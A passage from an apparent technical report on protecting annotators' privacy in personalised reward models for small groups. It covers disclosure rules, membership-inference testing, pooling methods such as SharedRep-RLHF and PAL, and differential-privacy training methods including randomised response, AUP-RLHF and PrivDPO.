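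Such groups are easy to create by accident. If users can leave any of PRISM's four attributes blank, the number of possible labels rises from 1,152 to 2,268, and many of the groups they describe are subsets of others.

Checking each group's size separately would miss these cases. Ritchie treats the difference between two tables as an implicit table about whoever appears in only one of them. A developer can therefore count the people who belong to the larger group but not the smaller one, and apply the minimum to that number too. In the Buddhist example, the number is one. For two groups with hundreds of members, the rule may be stricter than necessary, because training error would probably hide one person's vote.

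Disclosure risk also depends on who can see which results. In the engineers' example, the EDPB considers the sixth salary exposed only to people who can obtain both the internal report and the published total. A company could therefore offer different groups to different customers, but only if the customers were unlikely to share their results.

### What human checkers add

Research data centres combine fixed rules with human review. Trained staff who are independent of the researcher check results before they leave the centre, and can allow exceptions to the rules. Ritchie advises these staff to assume at first that a result is safe, then look for a plausible chain of events that would expose someone. Otherwise they could keep thinking of unlikely attacks indefinitely.

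Disclosure from the small group's model could plausibly take only a few steps and no technical skill. A colleague who knows the five annotators' names opens an internal page of scores and sees that the model scores religious comfort far above the alternatives.

Ritchie's approach also relies on protections outside the review. His guide assumes that researchers may make mistakes but won't deliberately breach confidentiality, because the data centre has already checked who they are. The users of a public reward model haven't gone through such checks.

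The EDPB's draft also sets a higher standard than Ritchie's starting assumption. Like the board's opinion on AI models, it requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the data, and it counts an attack as successful even if it identifies only one person.

### Checks on trained models

Some guidance covers machine learning, mainly models trained in trusted research environments, secure systems where approved researchers analyse confidential data. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues drafted recommendations in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022) because these environments lacked mature ways to check models. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes such checking as a specialist activity.

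Brännvall and colleagues report that GRAIMATTER, the project behind the green paper, asks staff to check a model before it leaves the secure environment. The checks include simulated membership inference attacks and attempts to infer an unknown attribute of someone in the data. Staff run them using data held back from the researcher, and should not rely on average results alone.

The UK project SACRO maintains SACRO-ML, a set of free tools for checks of this kind. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced an early version called AI-SDC. Before training, the tools warn researchers about settings likely to make a model reveal its data. After training, they run membership and attribute attacks on the model. According to SACRO's documentation, version 1.4.0 improved support for PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to build language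 models.

Findata, the Finnish authority that controls access to health data for research, asks applicants to complete a questionnaire about how they built their model and intend to use it. Attack testing is one of many topics the questionnaire covers.

None of these procedures, as Brännvall and colleagues describe them, includes a separate check for parameters that only one group's data affects. A developer could add one by listing the parameters specific to each group, counting the annotators whose data affects them and running the attacks separately for each group. Holding back data would be harder for the small group, because leaving out even one annotator removes a fifth of its people. The developer would also need to adapt attribute attacks to infer which answer an annotator chose.

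The closest existing rule concerns ordinary statistical models. Ritchie explains that checkers usually require at least ten residual degrees of freedom, which for a simple regression means at least ten more observations than coefficients. This prevents someone from presenting a table of individual answers as a model.

If the developer counts votes, the small group's three free weights in SharedRep-RLHF leave 200 − 3 = 197 degrees of freedom, which easily passes the rule. Counting people leaves 5 − 3 = 2, which fails, and the group would need 13 members to pass. Counting people is the better guide to privacy because one person's 40 votes are not independent.

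The rule is much less useful when each group has a complete reward model. Even the small add-on that Verhoeven and colleagues trained has 22.5 million parameters, so a model trained on the large group's 20,000 votes would fail too. A rule that rejects every model can't help a developer decide which ones are safe, which is why the guidance for machine learning relies on simulated attacks.

### Where table rules stop working

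A statistical office can examine every number in a table before publishing it, but the developer of a reward model can't check every score in advance, because users can submit new prompts, answers and sometimes combinations of attributes. If nobody in the five-member group voted on a prompt, there is no cell to check, yet all five members' votes on other prompts may have influenced the score.

Statistical offices have a similar problem with online tools that let people design their own tables. The Government Analysis Function recommends protecting the underlying records before anyone generates a table, and then the tables too. For a reward model, this would mean protecting the votes during training and limiting what users can see afterwards.

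Repeated queries can undo some protections. Suppose a company rounds A's lead to the nearest whole number. An attacker could submit many slightly reworded prompts and average the rounded results, which may give a good estimate of the original lead. Adding random noise, which caused a dispute when the 2020 US census did it, has the same weakness if the company generates new noise for each request. Ritchie describes a remedy for tables, the cell-key method, which always gives the same combination of records the same noise. If a company used a similar method that tied the noise to the prompt's exact text, an attacker could get around it by rewording the prompt.

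Hiding the scores and showing only the preferred answer protects privacy less than it seems to. Brännvall and colleagues note that membership attacks can succeed against models that return only a label. With a reward model, an attacker could compare two answers to many others and use the resulting ranking to estimate the gap between their scores.

A company that runs the model as a service can limit queries, monitor users or shut the model down, but it can't take back answers it has already given or limit queries by someone who has a copy of the weights. Brännvall and colleagues also mention an AI company that found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The accounts were used to copy the models' abilities, not to identify people, but the case shows that a limit on each account may not restrict a determined attacker.

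An attacker interested in the small group would need only 80 requests to score both answers to all 40 pairs. A developer who uses the reward model to train a chatbot needs many thousands, so a limit on requests that allowed normal use would not prevent the attack.

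## Making groups larger or sharing data between them

Instead of withholding the scores of a group below the minimum size, a developer can recruit more members, merge the group with another, estimate its scores partly from everyone else's votes, or drop group labels altogether. All four reduce one person's influence on the scores, but only recruitment does so without making the scores less representative of the group.

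The table applies each option to one pair from the invented example. Four of the small group's five members chose A, compared with 40% of all 1,000 annotators. The last column shows how much the share changes if one member switches their vote.

| Option | Share for A | Effect of one switched vote |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the group of 5 | 80% | 20 points |
| Recruit 15 more members with the same tastes | 80% | 5 points |
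| Merge with a group of 15, 3 of whom chose A | 35% | 5 points |
| Borrow from all annotators | 48% | 4 points |
| Drop the label | 40% | 0.1 points |

Under the last three options, the scores would favour B, even though four of the five members chose A.

### Recruiting more members

Recruiting more members also makes unanimity rarer. If each member independently has an 80% chance of choosing A, the number of unanimous pairs falls from about 13 with five members to about 4 with ten and less than 1 with twenty. This requires the new members to judge the same pairs. If they write their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, each pair still has only one judge.

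Some annotator groups are hard to enlarge. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts how individual annotators will rate offensive text. They warn that members of seriously persecuted groups may not be safe identifying themselves and annotating data. They also suggest using such predictions to find the texts on which a particular community's views would be most useful. A developer with a small recruitment budget could do the same with preference pairs.

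A group may need far more members for accuracy than for privacy. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment with MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group, and found that the minority came close to parity only when it supplied about 20% of the data. In a pool with 995 other annotators, a group would need about 249 members to reach that share. However, the votes were simulated. The minority's share also rose together with its number of votes, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

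### Merging groups

Merging groups requires no setup, but the larger group dominates the result. In the table, merging with the group of 15 turns the smaller group's 80% preference for A into a 65% preference for B. Fleisig and colleagues make the related point that coarse questionnaire categories can erase the experiences of smaller or intersecting groups.

Merging groups that vote alike would distort their preferences least, but it would also give their members the least privacy. If all five members of one group and all 15 of the other chose religious comfort, the merged scores would still reveal everyone's vote. Merging groups that disagree hides individual votes better because it mixes them with opposing ones.

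### Borrowing from everyone else

Statisticians use the term shrinkage for averaging a small group's result with the overall result. A common formula gives the group's own mean a weight of

n/(n + k),

where n is the group size and k is a constant that sets how much the group borrows. With k = 20, the small group's weight is 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2, and the overall mean gets the other 0.8. The share for A becomes 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%.

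One switched vote now moves the result by 4 points instead of 20, and the group's gap above the overall share shrinks by the same factor, from 40 points to 8. Both must shrink together because the formula multiplies the group's whole mean by 0.2, and that mean includes both each person's contribution and whatever sets the group apart. The large group has a weight of 500/520 = 0.96, so its scores hardly change.

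Statisticians usually set k by dividing the variance within groups by the variance between groups. For a pair on which 40% choose A, k = 20 corresponds to groups that typically differ from the overall share by about 11 points. Shrinkage therefore works well for ordinary groups but badly for unusual ones, because a group that really is 40 points away from everyone else loses most of that difference.

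Shrinkage alone doesn't hide votes, because an attacker who knows the overall share and the weight can reverse the calculation: (48 − 32)/0.2 = 80. But the attacker must measure the scores more precisely. The score gaps for three and four votes differed by 0.98 before shrinkage and differ by 0.16 afterwards, so an error of 0.1 can make one look like the other.

Shrinkage also makes rounding more useful. The small group's six possible counts now give 32%, 36%, 40%, 44%, 48% and 52%. Rounded to the nearest 10%, one, two and three votes for A all become 40%, while four and five both become 50%. But zero votes become 30%, so the rounded figure would still reveal a unanimous vote for B.

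### Learning features that groups share

SharedRep-RLHF lets groups use each other's data more selectively. Mukherjee and colleagues designed it for minorities with too few votes to train an accurate reward model alone. They assume that groups with different tastes share some values, so everyone's votes can help identify the features that matter. Each group's votes then need only determine how much weight that group gives each feature. Training fits the features and weights together, and groups with similar tastes should end up with similar weights.

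The theoretical case is a comparison of two bounds on the error in a group's scores. For separate models, the main term of the bound is proportional to √(1/N_u), where N_u is the group's number of votes. For SharedRep-RLHF, it is proportional to √(1/N), where N is the number of votes from all groups. If a group has 200 of 40,000 votes and the constants are equal, the SharedRep-RLHF term is about 14 times smaller. However, the SharedRep-RLHF bound can't fully describe the error for very small groups, because nothing would determine the weights of a group with no votes. It is more convincing as a description of how well the method learns the shared features.

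Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The majority preferred short reviews, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones. For mathematics, the majority mostly wanted short answers, and the minority wanted answers that ask guiding questions. The table shows the chatbots' average scores by the minority's standards.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
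|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Chatbots trained on the true scores reached 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics. Sharing always helped with reviews, but with mathematics it hurt once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This is consistent with shrinkage, since a group with enough data of its own gains less from borrowing. The mathematics results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so small differences deserve little weight.

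The number of features, K, affects privacy as well as accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues used K = 2 for reviews, which leaves each group one free weight, and K = 16 for mathematics, which leaves 15. One weight can hold much less information about five people's votes than 15 can, but each person still has about a fifth of the influence over it.

### Describing people as mixtures

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individuals. The method uses everyone's votes to learn K prototypes, each representing a typical taste, and gives each annotator K weights that add up to one. In one version, a prototype is a point in a space of possible answers. An annotator's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes, and answers closer to it score higher. In the other version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the annotator's ideal point can change with the question.

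To add a new person, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only that person's K weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with enough annotators, the number of votes needed from each person grows with K rather than with the much larger number of dimensions in the model's representation of an answer.

PAL was tested on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. With two prototypes, it predicted 92.8% of choices by annotators in the training data and 91.6% of choices by new annotators, using ten votes from each new annotator. The best earlier methods predicted about 91% and 55%, respectively. But the two groups in this dataset differ only in whether they prefer long or short summaries, so a few votes are enough to identify someone's group.

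Evidence from real disagreement is weaker. PAL also predicted people's choices between AI-generated images slightly better than the leading model, but Chen and colleagues note that it needed only one prototype to do so, which allows no differences in taste. They suspect that strict annotator instructions made the votes in such datasets too uniform.

A developer could produce scores for the small group by averaging its members' weights, but each member would again supply a fifth of the average. PAL might also represent the group poorly, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it won't generalise to people whose tastes fall outside the range of its prototypes. If the other 995 annotators largely determine the prototypes, a small group with unusual tastes gets only the nearest available mixture. Adding prototypes could help, but if one of them ended up serving only those five people, the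 company would again have a separate model for them.

PAL creates another privacy problem, because an annotator's stored weights are a profile of one person. If ten votes are enough to place a newcomer, an attacker with the model and ten of someone's votes could estimate that person's weights and look for the closest stored match. This attack is hypothetical, but recommender systems face similar ones. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) covers attacks that detect whether a user or a single interaction was in the training data. A company that only needs group scores could delete the individual weights after training.

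### What shared features can reveal

Deleting the weights leaves the shared part of the model, which may still reveal whose data was used. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with a shared network and a small output layer for each person. The attacker, who could query only the shared network, submitted several items from one person, such as posts or photographs, and measured how closely related the outputs were. An unusual pattern suggested that the person's data had been used in training.

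The table shows the percentage of participants that the attacker identified while wrongly accusing 1% of non-participants.

| Data | Attacker has items used in training | Attacker has other items from the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow posts | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Photographs of celebrities | 61.2% | 2.9% |

This is the closest evidence on leakage from designs like SharedRep-RLHF and PAL, but it probably overstates their risk. Abascal and colleagues trained whole networks for 200 to 300 epochs. SharedRep-RLHF trains only a matrix and the groups' weights on top of a frozen language model, and the smallest versions of PAL train a small network on top of one. These designs have less capacity to memorise people's data, though PAL's larger versions train the language model too.

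The attack also relies on what each person wrote or looked like, not on their choices, so it couldn't tell apart annotators who all judged the same 40 pairs. It might work on data like PRISM's, where people wrote their own prompts.

Abascal and colleagues' theory supports pooling as a partial protection. They analyse a simple average of data from T people who each supply N records with d dimensions. The expected trace that one record leaves in the average is proportional to d/(NT), and the trace of a whole person is roughly proportional to d/T. These values are d/200 and d/5 for the small group alone, and d/40,000 and d/1,000 for all 1,000 annotators. Pooling makes both traces 200 times weaker, but a person is still about 40 times easier to trace than one of their votes.

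### Matching vote shares without groups

Pairwise calibrated rewards avoid group labels and annotator identities by matching the share of people who chose each answer. Halpern and colleagues train the first reward model to fit these shares, then train each later model on the remaining error and reweight all the models after each addition. They trained eight models on each of four datasets, and two to four were usually enough to match the votes better than any single model that always picks a winner.

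Without a group label, an attacker can't ask for the opinions of the five people in the small group. If all 1,000 annotators judged a pair, one vote would move the target by only 0.1 points. But three of the four datasets used human annotators, and in those, pairs had an average of only 3.5 to 7.6 judges. With four judges, one vote moves the target by 25 points. A colleague who knows who those four people are can attack the pair much as they would attack a group of four.

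The method can also overlook a small group almost completely. Leaving five people out of 1,000 changes a share by at most about half a percentage point, which adds only about 0.000025 to the squared error that Halpern and colleagues use to judge their models. They prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree sharply with most annotators without greatly increasing this error. The removal is meant to exclude extreme views, but it might also remove the function closest to a minority's preferences.

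### Learning from votes without identities

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also learn from votes without knowing who cast them, but aim to adapt to individuals later. They tested their method on simulated driving and robot tasks, so its application to chatbots is an inference. It has three steps:

1. A model turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numbers, and the software subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's.
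2. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, finds the main directions in which these differences vary.
3. A new user answers some comparisons, and the software gives more weight to the directions that best predict those answers.

Kalra and colleagues compared this version with one that links each person's votes. In a simulated kitchen where each user wanted a robot to do one of four tasks, the method predicted 72% of users' choices without identities and 78% with them. Robots trained on the resulting rewards showed a much larger difference, completing the preferred task 5% of the time without identities and 66% with them. A developer who checked only how well the reward model predicts votes would miss most of the performance lost by removing identities.

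The method could also miss a small group's preferences. The developer chooses in advance how many directions to keep, and the small group casts only 0.5% of the votes, so a direction that matters mainly to its members might not be kept. Producing scores for that specific group would also require answers from its members, and if only five people provided them, the group's scores would again depend on five people.

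None of the papers on SharedRep-RLHF, PAL, pairwise calibrated rewards or Kalra and colleagues' method includes a privacy attack in its main experiments. Chen and colleagues use "leakage" to mean test examples that also appear in the training data. The expected privacy benefits of all four methods are therefore inferred from their designs.

### Dropping labels and names

A developer can replace demographic labels with less intrusive questions for annotators. Fleisig and colleagues tried this with ratings of offensiveness from 0 to 4. Their model's average error was 0.88 using only the text, and 0.79 using either full demographics or just three answers: the annotator's race, their social media use and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Asking fewer questions therefore lost little accuracy, although race is still a sensitive thing to ask about.

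Survey answers can identify people, just as demographics can. Fleisig and colleagues used a dataset that had no annotator IDs. They found that fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one person, so they could use each set as a substitute ID.

Votes can identify people even without survey answers. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) studied film ratings by 500,000 Netflix subscribers, published without names. An attacker who knew two to eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's record, even if some of the information was wrong. The researchers matched some records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, which exposed the subscribers' apparent political preferences. The attack worked because few people rate the same films in the same way.

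The same could happen with a leaked file of votes. Removing group labels helps, because an attacker must then search 1,000 rows instead of five. But if each pair divides people evenly and votes are independent, an attacker who knows 15 of a person's votes would find only about 0.03 other matching rows on average. If 80% of people agree on each pair, the attacker would need about 25 votes to narrow the search to a similar degree.

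Written prompts make matching easier still. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines the European Commission's plan for anonymising search data before Google shares it. About 44% of the search records were unique, and the study matched some to public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. Conversations like PRISM's could expose annotators in the same way.

A company can go further by storing every vote separately, with nothing to show which votes came from the same person. Kalra and colleagues' method can learn from data in this form, and an attacker who found one vote couldn't use it to look up the same person's other 39. But the company also couldn't find an annotator's votes to delete them on request, or retrain without them to measure that person's influence.

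## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about one person's votes, whatever an attacker already knows. Larger groups, shared features and missing labels can make those votes harder to recover, but they don't set such a limit. Differential privacy works by adding randomness, and a small group has few votes to average it out. A group of 500 can protect single votes without losing too much of its signal, while a group of five loses most of its signal, and practically all of it if the company protects everything each person contributed.

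### The guarantee and its arithmetic

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one protected unit, such as a vote. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. A positive δ allows a small probability that this limit fails. Developers often set δ to about one in 100,000.

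*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) lists three standard rules for tracking a privacy budget through a whole project. The first is that later processing uses none of the budget if it doesn't access the votes again, so a company can query a protected reward model millions of times without weakening the guarantee.

Under the second rule, budgets add up when several releases use the same data. If a company trains one model for Buddhists and another for Buddhists under 60, each with ε = 1, the total for members under 60 is 2. Budgets also add up for annotators who remain in a group when the company retrains its model. Someone who withdrew before the retraining contributed only to the first model, so their total stays at 1, and comparing the two models can't reveal more about them than ε = 1 allows.

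The third rule covers data that don't overlap. If every annotator belongs to exactly one group and each group has its own model, the groups' privacy budgets aren't added together. MaxMin-RLHF uses the votes to sort people into groups, so the sorting would need its own share of the budget unless the company had already randomised the votes.

### One vote, one record or one person

A value of ε means little until the developer says what it protects.

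| Protected unit | What can differ between the two datasets | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | The choice on one preference pair | The company wrote the prompts and each person votes once |
| One record | A prompt, its two answers and the vote | People write their own prompts, once each |
| One person's votes | All of that person's choices | The company wrote the prompts and each person votes many times |
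| One person's records | Everything that person supplied | People hold several conversations of their own |

Label differential privacy protects annotators' votes but treats the prompts and answers as public. It suits the invented example but not PRISM's personal prompts. Cho and Sun give the example of a user who mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. Those details could identify the user even if the vote were protected.

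Neither kind of vote protection hides who took part, so neither hides who belongs to the group. To hide membership as well, the company would have to protect everything an annotator supplied and keep the list of annotators secret.

### Flipping votes at random

Randomised response is the simplest way to protect a vote. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. The annotator's software keeps the true vote with probability

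e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise records the opposite. With ε = 1, it keeps 73% of votes and flips 27%. A recorded vote for A is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to come from someone who chose A as from someone who chose B, which is exactly what the guarantee permits.

In the local model of differential privacy, the annotator's own device randomises each vote, so nobody at the company ever holds the true vote. This is attractive for small groups because colleagues may be the most likely attackers, and a leaked file of votes would contain only randomised ones.

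The company can correct for the flips on average. If a share p of the group chose A, the expected recorded share is 0.27 + 0.46p, so the company subtracts 0.27 from the recorded share and divides by 0.46. Dividing also magnifies the noise. The corrected share has a standard deviation of

√(0.73 × 0.27) / (0.46 × √n) ≈ 0.96/√n,

where n is the group size. This is 0.43 for five people and 0.043 for 500. The large group's 60% for religious comfort becomes 60% give or take about 4 points, which still shows a clear majority. In the small group, each recorded vote moves the corrected share by 43 points. If all five recorded votes happen to be for A, the corrected share is 158%.

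Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, express the effect of privacy noise as a smaller effective sample. Under randomised response, the effective number of votes is the actual number multiplied by [(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)]², which is about 0.21 when ε = 1. Five people then count as about one, and 500 count as about 107.

A larger privacy budget reduces the noise in the small group's results but weakens its members' privacy. With ε = 3, the standard deviation for five people falls to 10 points. The software then leaves 95% of votes unchanged, so an attacker who started out undecided about someone's vote could become 95% confident after seeing the record.

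### Correcting a reward model for the flips

A reward model trained on randomised votes as if they were genuine learns scores that are too close together. If 80% of a large group chose A, about 64% of the recorded votes will be for A, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.57. Even if everyone chose A, the expected share of recorded votes for A is only 73%, which gives a gap of 1.

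*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) introduces a new loss designed to remove this bias. A simpler approach is to build the flip probability into the Bradley-Terry model and find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The paper's proof that this works covers only values of ε above a threshold that depends on the size of the scores. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves that the simpler approach is close to the best possible at any ε, so a developer doesn't need the special loss, though neither method recovers the information lost in the flips.

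### Adding noise after counting

If annotators trust the company with their true votes, the company can add less noise. In this approach, called the central model, the company computes the exact share for A and then adds noise to it. One vote changes the share by 1/n, so the company can protect each vote with noise from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation √2/(nε). The distribution resembles a bell curve with a sharper peak. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is 28 percentage points for five people and 0.3 percentage points for 500.

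Trusting the company therefore reduces the noise by a factor of 15 in the large group but only 1.5 in the small one. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar pattern for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The extra error from privacy falls as 1/√n in the local model and as 1/n in the central model. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations on synthetic data, and the bounds describe large samples better than a group of five.

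A company that needs only the preferred answer for each pair can use the exponential mechanism, which picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(ε × votes/2). The table compares it with taking the majority of randomised votes, again with ε = 1.

| Members who chose A | Chance that most randomised votes are for A | Chance that the exponential mechanism picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 62% |
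| 4 of 5 | 77% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 300 of 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

So even when the small group is unanimous, the company would report the wrong preference on roughly one pair in ten.

### Protecting all of a person's votes

So far, ε = 1 has covered a single vote. Under simple addition, an annotator who casts 40 votes has a total ε of 40, which guarantees almost no privacy. To bring the total down to 1, the company must limit each vote to ε = 1/40 = 0.025. Randomised response then keeps a vote 50.6% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. More exact accounting methods allow a slightly larger ε per vote in return for a small δ, but they raise the figure only to about 51%.

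The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in a group's share for one pair, in percentage points.

| Protection with ε = 1 | Group of 5 | Group of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, randomised response | 43 | 4.3 |
| One vote, noise added after counting | 28 | 0.3 |
| One person's 40 votes, randomised response | 1,790 | 179 |
| One person's 40 votes, noise added after counting | 1,130 | 11 |

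A share can only lie between 0% and 100%, so noise with a standard deviation above 100 points makes the result uninformative. If the company allows a δ of one in 100,000, it can use noise from a normal distribution, which reduces the standard deviations in the last row to about 470 and 5 points. This makes person-level protection practical in the large group, but only if the company handles the true votes.

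With randomised response and a fixed privacy budget per person, collecting more votes from each person reduces the total information. If each of the 500 members casts one vote with ε = 1, the votes carry as much information as 107 unrandomised votes. If each member casts 40 votes and splits the same budget across them, all 20,000 votes carry as much information as three unrandomised votes.

Differential privacy limits how much any algorithm can learn about a group of five. If changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, changing all five people's data multiplies it by at most e^(5ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the model can contain at most about seven bits of information about the five members' votes, equivalent to the answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Recording which option the group prefers in each of 40 unrelated pairs would take up to 40 bits. For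 a group of 500, the limit is about 721 bits, which is ample. A model can still estimate the small group's scores from everyone else's votes, but those scores will mostly reflect other people's preferences.

### Adding noise during training

Real reward models don't store a share for each pair, so developers usually add the noise to the training updates. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats four steps:

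1. Pick a random batch of votes and compute each vote's gradient.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that no vote can pull harder than that.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy average.

To protect each person, the developer averages all of that person's gradients before step 2, so the limit applies per person. One member of the small group has 100 times the weight of one member of the large group, so the small group needs noise 100 times as strong for the same privacy budget.

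The method also adds noise to every parameter, even those the vote barely affected. Jiang and colleagues combined DP-SGD with DPO to train a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Even with ε = 16, it agreed with only 55% of the annotators' choices on new pairs, compared with about 64% without differential privacy. Training also took six times as long.

Cho and Sun reduced the problem by training far fewer parameters. They froze a language model, Gemma-2B-IT, and trained only a final layer that turns its features into a reward. Each vote's gradient in such a layer has a known maximum length, so step 2 rarely distorts anything. They applied differential privacy only to this reward model, then used it to choose among answers written by an unchanged chatbot. Choosing the answers used no more of the privacy budget, by the rule on later processing.

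### What the experiments have covered

None of the main experiments with private training used a group as small as five. In the table, accuracy means the share of new pairs on which the model agrees with the annotator.

| Work | Protected unit | Training data | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | One record | 32,000 pairs | 0.5 | 58.9% accuracy |
| | | | 2 | 59.7% accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | One vote | 161,000 pairs | 0.5 | 59.4% accuracy |
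| | | | 1 | 63.6% accuracy |
| | | | No protection | 64.8% accuracy |

The accuracy of Cho and Sun's model barely changed with the privacy budget. They suggest the frozen features limited the model more than the noise did. In the same experiment, two methods that added noise to the chatbot's own training reached only 52% to 53%. Those figures are based on the probabilities the chatbots assigned to each answer, so they aren't quite comparable to the model's accuracy.

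Cho and Sun's simulations used the smallest samples, with as few as 100 artificial comparisons and seven features. In one setting with ε = 1 and 100 comparisons, their method fell 0.32 short of the best achievable score, while private DPO fell 0.18 short. With 1,000 comparisons, their method did better, falling 0.07 short compared with 0.09 for private DPO. An advantage measured on tens of thousands of pairs may therefore not hold for a small group.

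Their theory also implies that the error from privacy exceeds the ordinary statistical error when there are fewer than roughly 1/ε² records, ignoring constants and logarithms. That threshold is one record when ε = 1, but it rises to 1,600 if the company protects all 40 of a person's records by giving each one a budget of 0.025. The small group's 200 records fall below 1,600, while the large group has 20,000. The theorem also requires enough records to estimate every feature's effect, so it can't be relied on for a group of five.

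Cho and Sun trained one reward model for everyone. They leave open how to combine models for several user groups while preserving privacy.

### Protecting people with AUP-RLHF

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents AUP-RLHF, the most direct attempt to protect an annotator's whole set of votes. The method relies on averages varying less than single votes. If people have broadly similar tastes, their average gradients will be close together, and they will be closer still when each person casts more votes. One person can then change the overall result only a little, so the method needs less noise.

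At each update, the algorithm checks privately whether most people's averages lie close together, and stops training if they don't. Otherwise, it drops anyone whose average is close to those of fewer than half the people in the batch, keeps anyone whose average is close to those of at least two-thirds, and decides at random for the rest. The amount of noise it adds depends on how tightly the remaining averages cluster.

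Zhang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with 2,500 people supplying 10 votes each, and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people supplying 50 votes each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones the same chatbot wrote before preference training, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. With ε = 3, the chatbot based on Gemma-2-2B won 39% of comparisons, so the private training had made it worse. With ε = 8, it won 63%.

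They also varied the number of votes per person while keeping the total fixed. At ε = 1, going from 5 votes per person to 50, with a tenth as many people, raised the noise from 0.37 to 2.43. This is the closest direct evidence that a company can't make up for a shortage of people by collecting more votes from each.

The accuracy guarantee for AUP-RLHF holds only above a minimum number of people. With 40 votes per person, 16 features, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the published condition works out to about 290 people for each stage of training, so the guarantee does not cover a group of five.

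Dropping outliers creates another problem for minorities. If a company trained a single model on all 1,000 annotators, the algorithm could exclude five people with unusual tastes from many of the updates. If the company trained a model on those five alone, the algorithm could exclude a lone dissenter among them. Nobody appears to have tested either case, but both follow from how the algorithm chooses whom to keep.

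### Noise in one direction

PrivDPO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, protects single votes without adding noise to billions of parameters. It relies on the fact that, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a vote for A and a vote for B on a known pair of answers move the parameters in opposite directions along the same line. Only the position on that line depends on the vote, so only that position needs noise.

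Let ψ be the strength of the pull from the true vote, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the model currently disagrees with the annotator. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the pull would have been ψ − 1. With ε = 1, PrivDPO replaces ψ with

- ψ + 0.58, with probability 73%, or
- ψ − 1.58, with probability 27%.

These two values average out to ψ, so the training isn't biased. If the vote had gone the other way, the same two values would have been possible with their probabilities swapped, so seeing one of them reveals little about the vote.

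The probabilities are those of randomised response, and the offsets of 0.58 exactly correct for the flips. Averaging over n votes therefore leaves noise of 0.96/√n in the pull, the same formula as before. PrivDPO keeps noise in irrelevant directions out of a large model, but it doesn't reduce the noise that remains when a pair has only five votes.

On 161,000 pairs, PrivDPO with ε = 1 came within about a point of ordinary DPO, while uncorrected randomised response reached 60.3%. With ε = 0.5, PrivDPO raised accuracy to 65.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model and cut the vote-guessing attack's extra success on training votes from 7–10 percentage points to less than 1.

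Those budgets cover one vote during one pass over the data. At ε = 0.5 per vote, an annotator with 40 votes would have a total ε of 20, and Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's votes together to future work. Each extra pass draws fresh noise, which uses the budget again. With randomised response, the company can randomise each vote once, store the result and train on it as often as it likes without using more of the budget. This matters most for small groups, because developers have the most reason to make repeated passes over their data.

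A conventional reward model's gradient for a vote also lies on a line determined by the two answers, so the same method should work there, though this is an inference because Jiang and colleagues tested only DPO.

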